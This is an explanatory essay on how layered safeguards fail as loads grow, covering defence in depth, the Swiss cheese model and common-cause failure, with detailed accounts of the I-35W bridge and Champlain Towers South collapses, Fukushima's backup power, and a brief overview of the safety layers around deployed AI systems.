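# How layered safeguards fail as their loads grow: lessons from engineering and the evidence on AI

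## What are layered safeguards, and what does it mean to overload one?

Layered safeguards are several protections against the same harm, set up so that one can stop what another has missed. A nuclear plant has sealed fuel rods, backup pumps, a containment building and an emergency plan for the surrounding area. A hospital has more than one check that the surgeon is about to cut on the correct side. Companies that offer large AI models to the public protect them with filters, monitors and human reviewers. Each protection is called a layer, or safeguard, and engineers call relying on several layers "defence in depth".

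Designers count on the layers not all failing at once, so no single layer has to be perfect. That assumption can be false even when each layer looks good by itself. Two layers may depend on the same power supply, or a layer may be weaker than its designers believed because nobody tested it. The demands on a layer may also grow until it can't keep up, and the other layers then have to handle whatever it misses.

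### Defence in depth

The phrase "defense in depth" comes from the First World War, when the French and German armies dug a deep system of connected trenches and strong points to stop an enemy from breaking through the front. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has since made it an official metaphor, and the NRC's *Defense in Depth* traces its path into nuclear safety. The people responsible for the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, talked of "lines of defense": trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, and backup cooling and power. They also had a backup to the backup shutdown system, called the "last ditch" device, which would have wrecked the reactor to save the operators. The phrase "defense in depth" seems to have entered nuclear safety at Hanford in 1958. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian reactors in a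 1965 letter to Congress, and the term has remained in use.

By the 1990s the idea had a formal structure. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, sorts a plant's protections into five levels, each of which comes into play if the one before it fails. The first level is cautious design and good construction, meant to prevent trouble from starting. The second is the control and surveillance systems that detect and correct abnormal operation. The third is engineered safety features, which deal with the accidents the designers planned for. The fourth is meant to limit accidents worse than those, and the fifth is the emergency response outside the plant.

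Five levels protect much less if one event can disable several of them, and the report calls their independence "a key element". The NRC's glossary entry *Defense in depth* likewise specifies layers that are "independent and redundant". Redundancy, as NRC (2016) explains it, means that more than one component performs the same function, for example several pumps where one would do. Two pumps on the same power cable are redundant but not independent, because cutting the cable stops both.

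Independence has limits, according to the IAEA report. A fire, flood or earthquake can start an accident and also disable the equipment meant to cope with it, so designers put physical distance between redundant systems. For a few events, such as the sudden rupture of the reactor's pressure vessel, independent levels aren't feasible, so the report recommends choosing materials carefully, inspecting them regularly and building in extra strength.

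### The Swiss cheese model

Most people outside the nuclear industry know defence in depth through a drawing of sliced cheese by James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester who studied human error. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the drawing to a paper napkin in a pub in 1987. John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, drew overlapping planes to represent the parts of an organisation that ought to go right, and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, an Australian air-safety official, suggested depicting the planes as cheese slices a few years later. The version that became famous appeared in a medical journal, in *Human error* (Reason, 2000).

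In the model, each slice is a layer and each hole is a weakness in it. A hole in one slice normally does no harm, because the next slice is solid at that point. An accident happens only when holes in many slices line up and leave a clear path from the hazard to the victim. Reason attributed the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are the slips, mistakes and rule-breaking of people in direct contact with the system, such as the operators at Chernobyl who switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, managers and procedure writers leave in the system, often without making any mistake, such as an alarm that nobody trusts or a rota with too few staff.

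*Swiss Cheese Model*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), uses the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. One slice is the convention for marking left and right on X-ray films. Another is the rule that the surgeon signs the correct site when first meeting the patient. A third is a check of the records and the signed site in the operating room.

The drawing leaves out a good deal, including movement. Reason's text describes holes that continually open, shut and shift, but the holes in a printed slice never change. The drawing also can't show a layer wearing thin. According to Safeguard's *Pure Reason*, Reason once added a little mouse nibbling at one of the layers, which suggests that the omission bothered him too.

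A more serious omission is that the model ignores connections between the barriers. Larouzee and Le Coze quote the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who objected in 2011 that it assumes the barriers are independent. Often they aren't, as AHRQ's example shows. An emergency can weaken all the checks at once, because the surgeon may meet the patient for the first time in the operating room, a rushed technician may mislabel the film, and an unconscious patient can't confirm which side to sign.

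Reason defended the model by saying he had never intended it as a scientific theory that an experiment could refute. Larouzee and Le Coze add that the critics focus almost entirely on the 2000 drawing and ignore his earlier, more elaborate ones, including a 1995 version with feedback between its parts. Their point seems fair, but the 2000 drawing is the one people remember, and it encourages a particular calculation.

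### The product rule

If holes line up only by chance, the chance is easy to work out. Call the share of harmful cases that a layer fails to stop its miss rate, and the share that every layer fails to stop the joint miss rate. Suppose there are three layers and each misses 10% of harmful cases. Of 1,000 such cases, 100 get past the first layer, 10 of those get past the second, and 1 gets past the third:

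0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

This is the product rule, and it explains much of the appeal of layering. Under it, three mediocre protections that each let through one case in ten will together let through one in a thousand. Building a single layer that good might be very expensive, or impossible.

The rule holds only if the layers fail independently. In the example, the second layer has to miss 10% of the cases that the first layer missed, not just 10% of all harmful cases. But those cases are rarely a random sample. They tend to be odd or well disguised, so they may well be hard for the second layer too. In the extreme case, all three layers miss the same 10%, so the second and third add nothing and the joint miss rate is 10%, a hundred times the rate the rule gives. Real systems usually fall between independence and complete overlap, and engineers have worked out corrections for that.

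Safety standards build independence into their definitions. In the car industry's standard, as quoted in exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms*, failures are dependent when the probability of them happening together is not "the simple product of the unconditional probabilities". Chemical plants use layer of protection analysis to judge whether they have enough layers, and this method also depends on independence. HSE (2016), a set of slides from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, warns that the method requires every layer to be independent of every other, and of the system that controls the process, for each event that might start an accident. The same layer can therefore count for one event and not for another. Suppose an alarm gets its reading from the controller that keeps a tank at the right level. The alarm counts as a layer if a valve elsewhere sticks, but it shouldn't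 count if the controller fails, because it may well be reading the same false number.

### Load, capacity and margin

In practice, a layer's miss rate depends on how much the layer has to handle, but in the product rule it is fixed, like the size of a hole in a slice. A bookshelf illustrates the terms used to describe this dependence.

Suppose a shelf holding 40 kg of books rests on four brackets, each of which can hold 15 kg before it tears out of the wall. Suppose also that the brackets share the weight equally, though real ones wouldn't quite. The shelf's load is 40 kg, its capacity is 60 kg, and its margin, the difference between the two, is 20 kg. If one bracket fails, the other three carry a little over 13 kg each, and the shelf stays up.

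Now the owner adds another 10 kg of books. The load is 50 kg, still 10 kg below the shelf's limit, so nothing sags. But if one bracket fails, the other three have to carry almost 17 kg each, which is more than they can bear. The shelf looks the same as before, but once the load passed 45 kg, it could no longer hold if a bracket failed.

A safeguard's load can be electric current, requests to a server, alerts waiting for review, or difficult cases. A layer made of people has a limited capacity, like any other. If a reviewer can read 200 alerts properly in a shift and 150 arrive, there is room for 50 more. If 400 arrive, the reviewer skims them or leaves half unread. Either way, the layer misses more than it did before, and overloaded safeguards often fail like this, without visibly breaking. Average demand is a poor guide to how much capacity organisations need in dangerous fields such as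 air traffic control. Reason noted that the well-run ones have to keep enough for periods of very high peak demand.

The emergency operation is also a case of overload. Haste puts more load on every check at once, so their miss rates rise together when the hospital most needs the checks to be independent.

### Common-cause and cascading failure

Several layers can fail together in two ways. In a common-cause failure, a single cause disables several parts directly, without any part's failure causing another's. In a cascading failure, one part's failure causes the next, usually because its load shifts to the next part. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary of the car industry's safety standard, makes much the same distinction.

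Dave Lochbaum (2016), writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists in *DIBs on Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, illustrates a common cause with alarm clocks. Someone with an important appointment sets several clock radios, all plugged into the wall. One faulty clock no longer matters, but a power cut silences every clock. The mains supply is a shared dependency, meaning something that two or more layers rely on, so that its failure weakens them all. Adding a wind-up clock and a battery-powered phone protects against a power cut, but not against a sleepy owner who sets every alarm for 7 pm instead of 7 am.

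The shelf with 50 kg of books can fail by cascade. One bracket pulls out, which overloads the other three, and each further failure puts more weight on the brackets that remain. The same process can black out a region when it happens on a power grid. Harvard Electricity Policy Group's *Cascading* defines a cascade as an uncontrolled series of losses that starts with an incident at any location and spreads beyond the area studies had set in advance.

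The two need different remedies. Adding a tenth clock radio to the same circuit doesn't protect against a power cut, but adding a fifth bracket to the shelf helps because it can take some of the load from the others.

One accident can include both a common-cause failure and a cascading failure. Suppose damp at one end of the wall rots the plaster behind two of the brackets. Both come loose from the same cause, and then the two sound brackets, now carrying 25 kg each, tear out. A cascading failure can also be the root cause of a common-cause failure, as the ISO vocabulary notes. For example, a pump bursts, the water reaches a switchboard, and every alarm that the switchboard feeds stops working. The 1981 collapse of the Hyatt Regency walkway in Kansas City combined a shared weakness with a cascade. A construction error had left the hanging walkway overstressed from the start, and when one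 suspension rod failed, its neighbours took up the load and failed in sequence.

### The slow phase and the fast phase

Accidents of this kind tend to have a slow phase and a fast phase. In the slow phase, which can last for years, margin shrinks because load rises, as when the owner adds books a few at a time, or because capacity falls, as when the screws loosen. In the fast phase, a part fails and the failure spreads in minutes or less.

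Reason's two kinds of hole roughly fit this. Latent conditions can lie dormant for many years, while active failures have direct and usually short-lived effects. The fit isn't exact, because a latent condition may be a design flaw that hasn't changed since the first day, whereas in the slow phase something gets worse.

The slow phase leaves plenty of time to act, but it is hard to notice because a system with a small margin behaves the same on an ordinary day as one with a large margin. The fast phase often leaves very little time. A bookshelf collapses too quickly for its owner to act, but in most severe reactor accidents, according to the IAEA report, operators have a substantial period to act before damage to the core becomes unavoidable.

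### The layers around an AI system

A deployed AI system, meaning one that people are actually using, commonly has some or all of these layers:

- Trained refusals: the developer trains the model itself to decline harmful requests.
- Filters on inputs and outputs: separate software checks what users send and what the model returns.
- Monitors of actions or reasoning: software watches the steps an AI agent takes, or the reasoning it writes down, and flags or blocks the dangerous ones.
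- Human review: people examine flagged cases, or approve risky actions before they go ahead.
- Account enforcement: the provider warns, restricts or bans users who keep attempting misuse.

The simplest filters and monitors are rule layers, sets of fixed, hand-written patterns that use no AI model. Others are small models trained only for filtering or monitoring. A third kind is the LLM judge, a large language model like those behind chatbots, which the provider prompts to decide whether an input, output or action is safe.

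The layers also pass work to one another. When a provider makes a filter more sensitive, human reviewers receive more flagged cases but have no more time to review them. For reviewers, "load" means the same thing as it does for a bracket. Its meaning is less obvious for a refusal that a developer has trained into a model. The model doesn't tire, but it may receive harder cases than it did a year ago.

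## What happened at the I-35W bridge and Champlain Towers South?

The I-35W highway bridge in Minneapolis and Champlain Towers South, a block of flats in Surfside, Florida, each stood for 40 years before collapsing, in 2007 and 2021 respectively. From the day they opened, parts of both had only about half the strength the design codes required. Both also grew heavier over the years, partly because of work meant to protect them.

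The main account of the I-35W bridge collapse is *Collapse of I-35W Highway Bridge* (2008), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The main account of the collapse of Champlain Towers South, a block of flats, is *Video Transcript* (2026), in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) presented its technical findings after nearly five years of work.

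### The bridge's connecting plates

The I-35W bridge carried eight lanes of traffic across the Mississippi. Its main section rested on two parallel steel trusses beneath the road, which were frames of straight beams joined into triangles. At each truss's 56 connection points, builders riveted steel sheets called gusset plates to both sides of the beams to hold them together. Forces pass from one beam to another through these plates, so a truss with weak plates is weak even if its beams are strong.

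The bridge also had no alternative load paths, so if certain parts failed, no others could take over their load and the bridge would fall. Its designers, Sverdrup & Parcel, had considered using four trusses but recommended two because they cost less. Engineers didn't recognise this vulnerability in truss bridges of this type until the late 1970s, about a decade after the bridge opened in 1967. Bridges without alternative load paths depend on every critical part being as strong as their designers believe. They aren't inherently unsafe, and the United States had more than 19,000 of them in 2007.

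On the I-35W bridge, 24 of the plates were half an inch thick when they should have been about an inch. The collapse began at some of these plates, at U10, a connection point on the top edge of each truss near the south end of the river span. The steel met its specification and the builders had followed the drawings, so the mistake was in the design.

The NTSB concluded that the firm had never done all the necessary calculations for these plates, though it had done them correctly for the floor trusses, which ran crosswise under the deck. The only surviving figures for the main plates were on unchecked sheets from early in the design, which a former employee had kept. Those sheets covered the forces along the top and bottom of a truss but not the forces from the diagonal beams, which mattered far more at U10.

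The I-35W bridge lasted 40 years with half-strength plates because its safety factor made up for the design error, according to *I-35W Bridge over the Mississippi River* (Hill, McGormley and colleagues, 2008). Wiss, Janney, Elstner, the engineering firm that Minnesota hired to investigate, produced the study. The code required a safety factor of slightly less than two, so a part had to be able to hold nearly twice its design load, the heaviest load that the designers planned for. Plates of half the proper strength could still hold roughly the design load. Ordinary traffic loaded them less heavily than that, so the bridge stood, but little margin was left for other problems.

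### Added weight

In 1977 the Minnesota Department of Transportation (Mn/DOT) thickened the I-35W bridge's concrete deck. Road chemicals were corroding the steel bars inside bridge decks in states like Minnesota, so Mn/DOT wanted 3 inches of concrete above the bars instead of 1.5. The new layer added more than 3 million pounds (about 1,400 tonnes), which the NTSB gives as a 13.4% increase in the bridge's own weight. In 1998 Mn/DOT replaced the median barrier and outer railings, which were deteriorating and no longer met safety standards. That added another 1.13 million pounds, which the NTSB gives as a 6.1% increase.

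These percentages are inconsistent. If 3 million pounds was 13.4% of the bridge's weight, the bridge weighed at least 22 million pounds before the 1977 work. If 1.13 million pounds was 6.1%, it weighed only about 18.5 million in 1998, when it should have been heavier. The percentages must have different bases, perhaps because they cover different parts of the bridge. After the collapse, Mn/DOT added them to get a rise of 19.5% over the 1967 weight, so that total is approximate.

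The load on a single beam is a better guide. One diagonal beam in the west truss pressed against the plates at U10 with a force of more than 2 million pounds at the time of the collapse. Federal engineers used a computer model to work out how its load had grown:

| Stage | Load in the diagonal, as a share of its design load |
|---|---|
| Original bridge, 1967 | 77% |
| After the 1977 deck layer | 90% |
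| After the 1998 barriers | 95% |
| After workers removed old concrete in 2007 | 91% |
| With the traffic at the time of the collapse | 93% |
| With construction materials and vehicles | 105% |

The first four rows exclude traffic, so they show that the permanent load in this beam rose by nearly a quarter between 1967 and 1998. The beam could easily bear that, and properly designed plates could have too.

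The added concrete guarded against corrosion, and the permanent barriers guarded against crashes. During the 1998 work, Mn/DOT also put 1.6 million pounds of temporary barriers on the bridge to protect the workers and the new concrete. These were sensible responses to real hazards, but they all added load to plates that nobody had checked.

Added weight can reduce the safety margin of even a soundly designed bridge. The Blatnik bridge, between Minnesota and Wisconsin, had adequate gusset plates when it opened in 1961. In the early 1990s it received 2 inches of extra concrete. When Mn/DOT reviewed its truss bridges after the I-35W collapse, it found that 16 of the Blatnik plates no longer had the safety factor they should have. The agency closed two of the bridge's four lanes in May 2008 and had the plates strengthened the next month.

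### Why the checks missed the plates

Several layers of checking stood between the design error and the public. Sverdrup & Parcel had its own checkers, state and federal officials reviewed the design, and the state later rated the bridge's strength and inspected it every year.

The firm's checkers reviewed each calculation more than once, but their procedure had no step for confirming that every necessary calculation existed. The officials had the firm give up a high-strength steel in the truss beams and objected to a lopsided rivet pattern at one connection, but they didn't notice that the calculations for the gusset plates were missing. Mn/DOT had a procedure for checking consultants' figures but didn't apply it to gusset plates.

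Load ratings offered another chance. A load rating estimates how much traffic a bridge can safely carry. Leaving out the safety allowances that engineers apply to each weight, the formula is:

rating factor = (capacity − load from the bridge's own weight) ÷ load from standard traffic

A result below 1 means the part can't safely carry that traffic, and the weakest part sets the rating for the whole bridge. Extra concrete makes the top of the fraction smaller, so a rating ought to reveal lost margin. But the national guidance dealt with beams and gave no method for evaluating gusset plates, and the common rating software couldn't include them. Engineers generally assumed the plates were stronger than the beams they joined, and the NTSB knew of no earlier highway bridge collapse caused by badly designed gusset plates. Leaving the plates out simplified the analysis and didn't seem to make it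 less accurate.

The official rating rose from 28.6 tons in 1979 to 36 tons in 1995 even as the bridge got heavier, most likely because Mn/DOT had switched to a calculation method that usually gives higher numbers. In 1997 an engineer recalculated the rating to allow for the new barriers and got a slightly lower figure, but nobody entered it in the official record. Mn/DOT believed the weakest point was in the spans leading up to the main trusses, not in the trusses themselves.

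After the collapse, Mn/DOT reran its usual analysis at the NTSB's request, this time including the construction materials. Every beam passed, even under the load that brought the bridge down. The contractor never asked in writing to put the materials there. If it had, and if Mn/DOT had relied on this analysis alone, the NTSB thinks Mn/DOT would probably have agreed. The NTSB has since recommended that owners of such bridges recalculate capacity, including that of the plates, before making changes that may significantly increase the stresses.

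Mn/DOT inspected the bridge more often than the rules required. The bridge had been officially "structurally deficient" for 16 years because of rust, poor welds and other faults that turned out to be unrelated to the collapse. The state also paid for special studies of metal fatigue, the slow cracking that repeated loads can cause. Hill and colleagues note that neither the University of Minnesota's 1999–2001 study nor a later one by the consulting firm URS evaluated the main gusset plates. One of URS's proposals was to reinforce 52 important truss members, which would not have strengthened the plates at U10.

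Photographs from 1999 and 2003 show the edges of the weak gusset plates bowing by roughly half an inch to an inch. A state inspection engineer had noticed this, discussed it with a colleague and concluded that it dated from the bridge's construction. He thought so partly because he had learned as a student that gusset plates were overdesigned, with safety factors of two to three. The bowing never went into a report because, he said, inspections were for finding deterioration, not construction or design problems.

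The NTSB couldn't establish when the plates had bowed, but it regarded the bowing as a symptom of their weakness. Hill and colleagues calculated that the initial bowing would have reduced the plates' strength by only a few per cent, so it mattered far more as a warning than as a cause of the collapse.

Several checks depended on the unverified assumption that gusset plates were stronger than the beams. It kept the plates out of the ratings and helped an experienced inspector explain away the bending. More frequent ratings or inspections of the same kind would probably have missed the problem too.

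### The afternoon of 1 August 2007

In the summer of 2007 a contractor was repaving the bridge. By about 2:30 p.m. on 1 August, workers had set out eight piles of sand and gravel, a water tanker, a cement tanker and other equipment for a concrete pour that evening. The materials, equipment and workers together weighed an estimated 578,735 pounds (about 260 tonnes). The concrete would set quickly and had to go down within an hour of mixing, so it made sense to keep the ingredients close by. The piles were in the closed lanes on the west side, almost directly above U10.

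For an earlier pour in July, the foreman had asked a state construction inspector whether he could put materials on the bridge. The inspector showed no concern, and the foreman took that as permission. He had asked because moving the piles later would take time and labour, and he didn't raise their weight as an issue. The weight wasn't an obvious worry, because workers had already removed about 585,000 pounds of old concrete from the two lanes, slightly more than they now put above U10.

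But the old concrete had been spread along the whole bridge, while the new load was concentrated in one place. The new load was about 3% of the bridge's weight but about 11% of the load in the critical diagonal. Hill and colleagues put the total load in that diagonal at between 2.3 and 2.4 million pounds, and their two estimates of the connection's capacity were 2.3 and 2.39 million pounds, so there was essentially no margin.

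At about 6:05 p.m. the plates at U10 on the west truss gave way. The upper end of the diagonal slid sideways, the plates around it buckled and tore, and the rest of the connection dropped down over the beam. The matching connection on the east truss had the same undersized plates and failed almost immediately, so the second truss couldn't hold the bridge up. Within seconds most of the centre span was in the river, and about 1,000 feet of the truss structure collapsed in all. The part that fell was carrying 111 vehicles, including a school bus with 63 students. Thirteen people died and 145 were injured.

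The NTSB concluded that plates designed to the code would have carried everything on the bridge that day, and that the weak plates wouldn't have been overloaded if the same sand and gravel had been spread out as finished paving.

### Other explanations of the bridge collapse

Hill and colleagues agree with the NTSB about where the failure began and how weak the plates were. They add a possible reason the bridge held for a few hours after the materials arrived. The trusses sat on rollers that let the steel expand in hot weather. If the rollers stuck, the trapped expansion would have taken some of the load off the critical diagonal. In their model, warming the whole structure by 40°F removed 62,000 pounds from that diagonal, about 23% of the load that traffic and construction had added to it. That relief would have ended if the steel cooled in the early evening or if a roller suddenly slipped.

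The NTSB also found that heat reduced the stress on the plates, so it ruled out temperature as a cause. Heat could still have delayed the collapse. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that there isn't enough information to measure this effect, and suggest that the delay may have instead occurred because the steel could stretch a good deal before it broke. Either explanation affects only the hour of the collapse.

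Hao (2010), in *I-35W Bridge Collapse*, explains the design error differently. He attributes the thin plates to a one-dimensional model of the bridge that gave too little weight to the forces from the diagonal beams. That fits the early calculation sheets, though the NTSB describes the error as a failure to do the calculations, and Hill and colleagues say its source can't be identified with certainty. Hao also criticises the connections between the floor and the main trusses, which in his view spread the load poorly and reduced the structure's ability to share it. This goes further than the official investigation, which found no significant fault in the truss design beyond the main connections.

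The University of Minnesota's fatigue study had overlooked the plates, but it proved useful after the collapse. Its researchers had photographed the area around U10 to record the positions of their strain gauges, and some of the photographs showed the bowed plates. Mn/DOT said it had never received the photographs. Federal engineers also used the study's strain measurements to calibrate their model of the bridge.

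None of this work challenges the central finding that the plates had about half the required strength. But if Hao is right about the floor connections, thicker plates would have corrected only one of the bridge's weaknesses.

### The pool deck at Champlain Towers South

Champlain Towers South, completed in 1981, was a 12-storey block of 136 flats with a penthouse on top. A pool deck and a parking deck on its south side formed the roof of an underground garage. The decks were concrete slabs that rested directly on the garage columns in most places.

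A concrete slab that rests directly on a column can fail by punching shear. The weight on the slab bends it downwards around the column, and diagonal cracks open inside it. If the cracks grow too wide, the concrete around the column breaks away and the slab drops, as if the column had punched through it.

An engineering firm working for NIST checked the original design and found that much of the pool deck and part of the parking deck didn't meet the code of the time. In some places the design provided less than half the required strength. NIST also found limitations in the codes themselves.

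The builders then made the slab weaker than the drawings specified. Steel bars near the top of a slab resist the bending over each column, and they work best close to the surface. The drawings called for three quarters of an inch of concrete above the bars, but the builders generally left about 2 inches. They also spaced the bars near the columns 20% to 40% too far apart. In one example, only two bars in each direction passed over the column instead of the required four.

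Large planters that weren't on the drawings added more weight to the finished pool deck, and they held palm trees for much of the building's life. In 1996 and 1997, after years of cracks and leaks, the condominium association had the deck repaired. Workers took up most of the old tiles and laid a waterproof membrane, with sand and new paving on top. Like the bridge's added concrete layer, this work was meant to stop corrosion but added load to a structure that was already too weak.

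At Surfside the corrosion continued anyway, reducing the structure's capacity while its load was rising. The deck still leaked, and in some places the concrete contained enough chloride to keep the steel rusting.

Less is known about the checks that should have caught these problems. No available records show whether the design engineer approved the changes to the steel or whether site inspectors noticed them. The owners responded to the leaks and rust, but waterproofing could not correct the slab's original lack of strength.

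### How NIST tested the connections

To find out how much load the connections could bear, researchers at a US university built eight full-scale copies for NIST. Each had part of a column and a slab 10 feet 6 inches square. The concrete mix was as close as possible to the original, with stone from what NIST believes was the same source near Miami. The researchers used salt water and an electric current to corrode the top steel in some of the copies, then loaded each slab with eight hydraulic jacks until it failed.

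NIST combined the test results with a theory that predicts punching shear from the width of the critical crack, which widens as the slab tilts more steeply around the column. It used a computer model to calculate the load and tilt at each connection, and the tests and theory to determine when the connection would fail. NIST found that six connections in the pool deck could have failed first. Photographs and eyewitness accounts then pointed to two of them.

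The evidence on corrosion is less direct. NIST's tests and earlier research both show that moderate corrosion can significantly weaken a connection. But investigators recovered little steel from some of the most critical connections, so they relied on nearby samples, which had moderate to high corrosion. NIST therefore calls corrosion the most likely final factor and attributes most of the lost margin to the original design and construction.

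### Three weeks of warning

NIST believes the first connection failed in early June 2021, about three weeks before the tower fell. A long crack appeared in a planter wall on the pool deck, where a photograph taken 14 months earlier shows no damage. A nearby gate jammed because one side had sunk just under half an inch.

The concrete around the failed connection held the slab up and passed its load to neighbouring columns. Over the next three weeks, cracks grew and loads shifted through the deck, according to the press release on NIST's findings (NIST, 2026). The neighbouring connections had little margin, so the deck was vulnerable to a cascading failure.

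About a week before the collapse the gate jammed again, and this time it had dropped about an inch. In the garage, long-standing ceiling leaks dried up, and water began running down all four sides of one column instead. The flow increased every day. NIST takes this as a sign that the slab had failed around that column too and was sinking, so water drained towards it. The slab had probably dropped an inch or two at each of the two columns.

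*Champlain Towers South Investigation Nears Completion of Technical Work*, a September 2025 NIST update, also mentions a sliding glass door that came off its frame. All these signs were in a small area of the pool and parking decks. On 23 June, the day before the collapse, someone noticed that a planter had separated from the deck. That afternoon another leak started in the garage ceiling, and by about three hours before the collapse it was running like a tap.

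Investigators have since marked these signs on one plan of the building, which makes them easy to connect. At the time, different people saw different signs, which looked like separate maintenance problems in a building with a long history of leaks.

### From the pool deck into the tower

The last car entered the garage about nine minutes before the tower fell, and nobody there reported a fallen slab. Soon afterwards, residents heard crackling noises. About six minutes before the tower fell, people saw that the parking deck was collapsing or had collapsed. Witnesses then watched the pool deck collapse section by section towards the tower. Someone called emergency services at 1:16 a.m. to report what they thought was an earthquake.

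NIST can't say exactly what order the connections failed in. In the sequence it considers most likely, the failure spread from the first two columns to their neighbours and then pulled the deck's southern edge off its supporting wall. Finally, the deck tore away from the tower on its northern side, which made the accident so deadly. NIST says the disastrous part of the collapse wouldn't have happened if the failure had stopped at the edge of the tower.

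Two concrete beams connected the deck to the joints beneath a pair of tower columns. Each joint held up 13 storeys. When the deck fell, it ripped out the beams and some of the joints' concrete. The joints also had weaknesses from the original design and construction. Their concrete had a lower design strength than the columns above and below, and most of the joint lacked the steel ties that keep a column's upright bars from buckling.

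NIST also tested this step at full scale. Researchers built two copies of the joint, put 650,000 pounds on the column and broke the beam away as the falling deck would have. The joint lost strength, the column began to drop and its steel bars buckled. The researchers then stopped the test for safety.

In the real building, the damaged joints seem to have held for several minutes before they crushed. Security video shows the tower above them coming straight down at about 1:22 a.m. The collapse killed 98 people. The middle of the tower fell first, as its slab connections failed one after another. As it fell, it pulled the eastern part sideways and then broke away, which set that part swaying. Without the middle to limit the sway, the eastern part leaned west until its lower columns failed.

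The western part of the tower survived. Along part of the boundary, a concrete wall stopped the collapse. Elsewhere, the floor slabs tore at a weak point before they could break the connections at the next row of columns. This weakness kept the falling part from pulling down the rest.

NIST found no event that set off the collapse, though it examined about two dozen scenarios for where and how the failure began. Residents had felt vibrations when crews building a tower next door drove steel sheets into the ground about 9 feet from the garage wall, but NIST calculated that these vibrations were too weak to damage the critical connections. It also ruled out sinkholes, hurricanes and the roof repairs under way at the time as significant causes. Concrete that is close to its limit can fail after a delay even if the load stays the same, which may be why the deck gave way on 24 June.

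When NIST last updated its findings page in August 2026, it had not yet published its final report with the full analysis and recommendations. NIST is confident in the findings but says that details may change if new evidence appears before the report comes out.

### What the two cases share, and where they differ

In both structures, a large initial error used up most or all of the safety factor, and decades without an accident made the structure seem stronger than it was. The loads added later weren't extraordinary. Hill and colleagues estimate that properly designed plates at U10 could have lost nearly half their strength and still held on the day of the collapse. NIST makes no comparable estimate for the pool deck, but says design and construction faults account for most of the missing margin there.

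Both trusses of the I-35W bridge had the undersized plates, and the pool deck at Champlain Towers South had poor connections throughout. When one part failed, the neighbouring parts that might have taken over its load therefore tended to have the same defect.

The I-35W bridge failed because its load rose to a capacity that had been too low since 1967. The plates at U10 had no corrosion. At Surfside, load rose and capacity also fell as the steel rusted, so a record of every load added to the pool deck would have shown only part of the decline in its safety margin.

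The warnings also differed. The bowing at U10 looked much the same in 2003 as in 1999, so comparing the photographs would not have shown it getting worse. The pool deck moved visibly for three weeks, and more signs appeared towards the end. Nobody on the bridge had time to react once its plates failed. In Surfside, the deck stood for weeks after a connection failed, and the tower fell several minutes after the deck.

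The bridge also had a clear trigger. Moving the sand and gravel would have prevented the collapse that evening, though the plates would have remained just as weak. NIST found no comparable trigger in Surfside in June 2021. By then, avoiding the deaths would probably have meant propping up the deck or evacuating the building, and someone would first have had to realise that a jammed gate, a cracked planter and a wet column had the same cause.

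## Why do redundant layers fail together?

Both trusses of the I-35W bridge had the same undersized plates, so the second truss could not act as a backup for the first. Other redundant layers can share a weakness in the same way. Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem since at least 1975, when US researchers studying reactor accidents recognised that dependent failures could defeat redundancy, according to the NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018). Nuclear engineers now have a database of such failures and formulas for estimating their effect. Software researchers later found that layers can fail together even when different people build them separately.

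### Shared causes and coupling factors

A common-cause failure needs a root cause and something that exposes several layers to it, which Rausand and Lundteigen call a coupling factor in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. Suppose a technician misunderstands a manual and sets both a pressure sensor and its backup wrongly. The misunderstanding is the root cause, and the shared technician is the coupling factor. If a different technician had set each sensor, the same misunderstanding would probably have affected only one. Other coupling factors include a shared design, software, procedures, location or environment.

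A single cause can make redundant layers fail at the same moment or at different times. A sudden shock can disable them all at once, while heat, damp or vibration may wear them down over weeks, so that they fail one after another.

Idaho National Laboratory keeps a database of common-cause failures at US nuclear plants for the NRC. Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, give four criteria that an event has to meet:

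- Two or more components in the same system at the same plant fail or deteriorate.
- They do so close enough together to put the system's task in doubt.
- The failures have a single cause, and a coupling factor makes the other components in the group susceptible to it.
- Equipment outside the components' own boundary didn't cause the failures.

The last criterion excludes two undamaged pumps that stop when their shared power cable is cut, because the fault is in the cable. Analysts include known shared dependencies like that explicitly in their model of the plant. They use the database to estimate the shared causes that nobody has modelled individually.

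### The flooding of Fukushima Daiichi's backup power

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan from the electricity grid. Three of the plant's six reactors were running. They shut down automatically, but their fuel still gave off heat, and most of the cooling equipment needed electricity. The plant had 13 emergency diesel generators. One was out of service for maintenance, and the other 12 started.

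About 50 minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami some 14 to 15 metres high reached the plant, where the ground around the four worst-hit reactors was 10 metres above sea level. Eleven of the 12 generators stopped supplying power, according to the official investigations by Japan's parliament and the IAEA. Many were in basements that flooded. Most also relied for cooling on seawater pumps along the shore, which the wave wrecked.

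Three of the generators were air-cooled, so they could run without the pumps. Two of these stayed dry, but the switchgear that should have distributed their power was in a flooded basement. The third, at Unit 6, kept running, and its switchgear also stayed dry, so operators could use it to cool Units 5 and 6. Units 1, 2 and 3 had no such supply, and their cores melted.

The air-cooled generators show how diversity can remove one coupling factor and leave another. They did not depend on the shore pumps, but two of them still depended on equipment below the flood level. The number of generators was a poor measure of protection because one wave could reach nearly everything they needed.

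The assumed tsunami height was also unverified. The original design allowed for a wave of 3.1 metres, and the plant's owner, TEPCO, later raised the figure to about 6 metres. A TEPCO trial calculation in 2008 gave a height of 15.7 metres, but by 2011 the company had not protected the plant against such a wave. The parliamentary commission found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching site level could cause a total loss of power.

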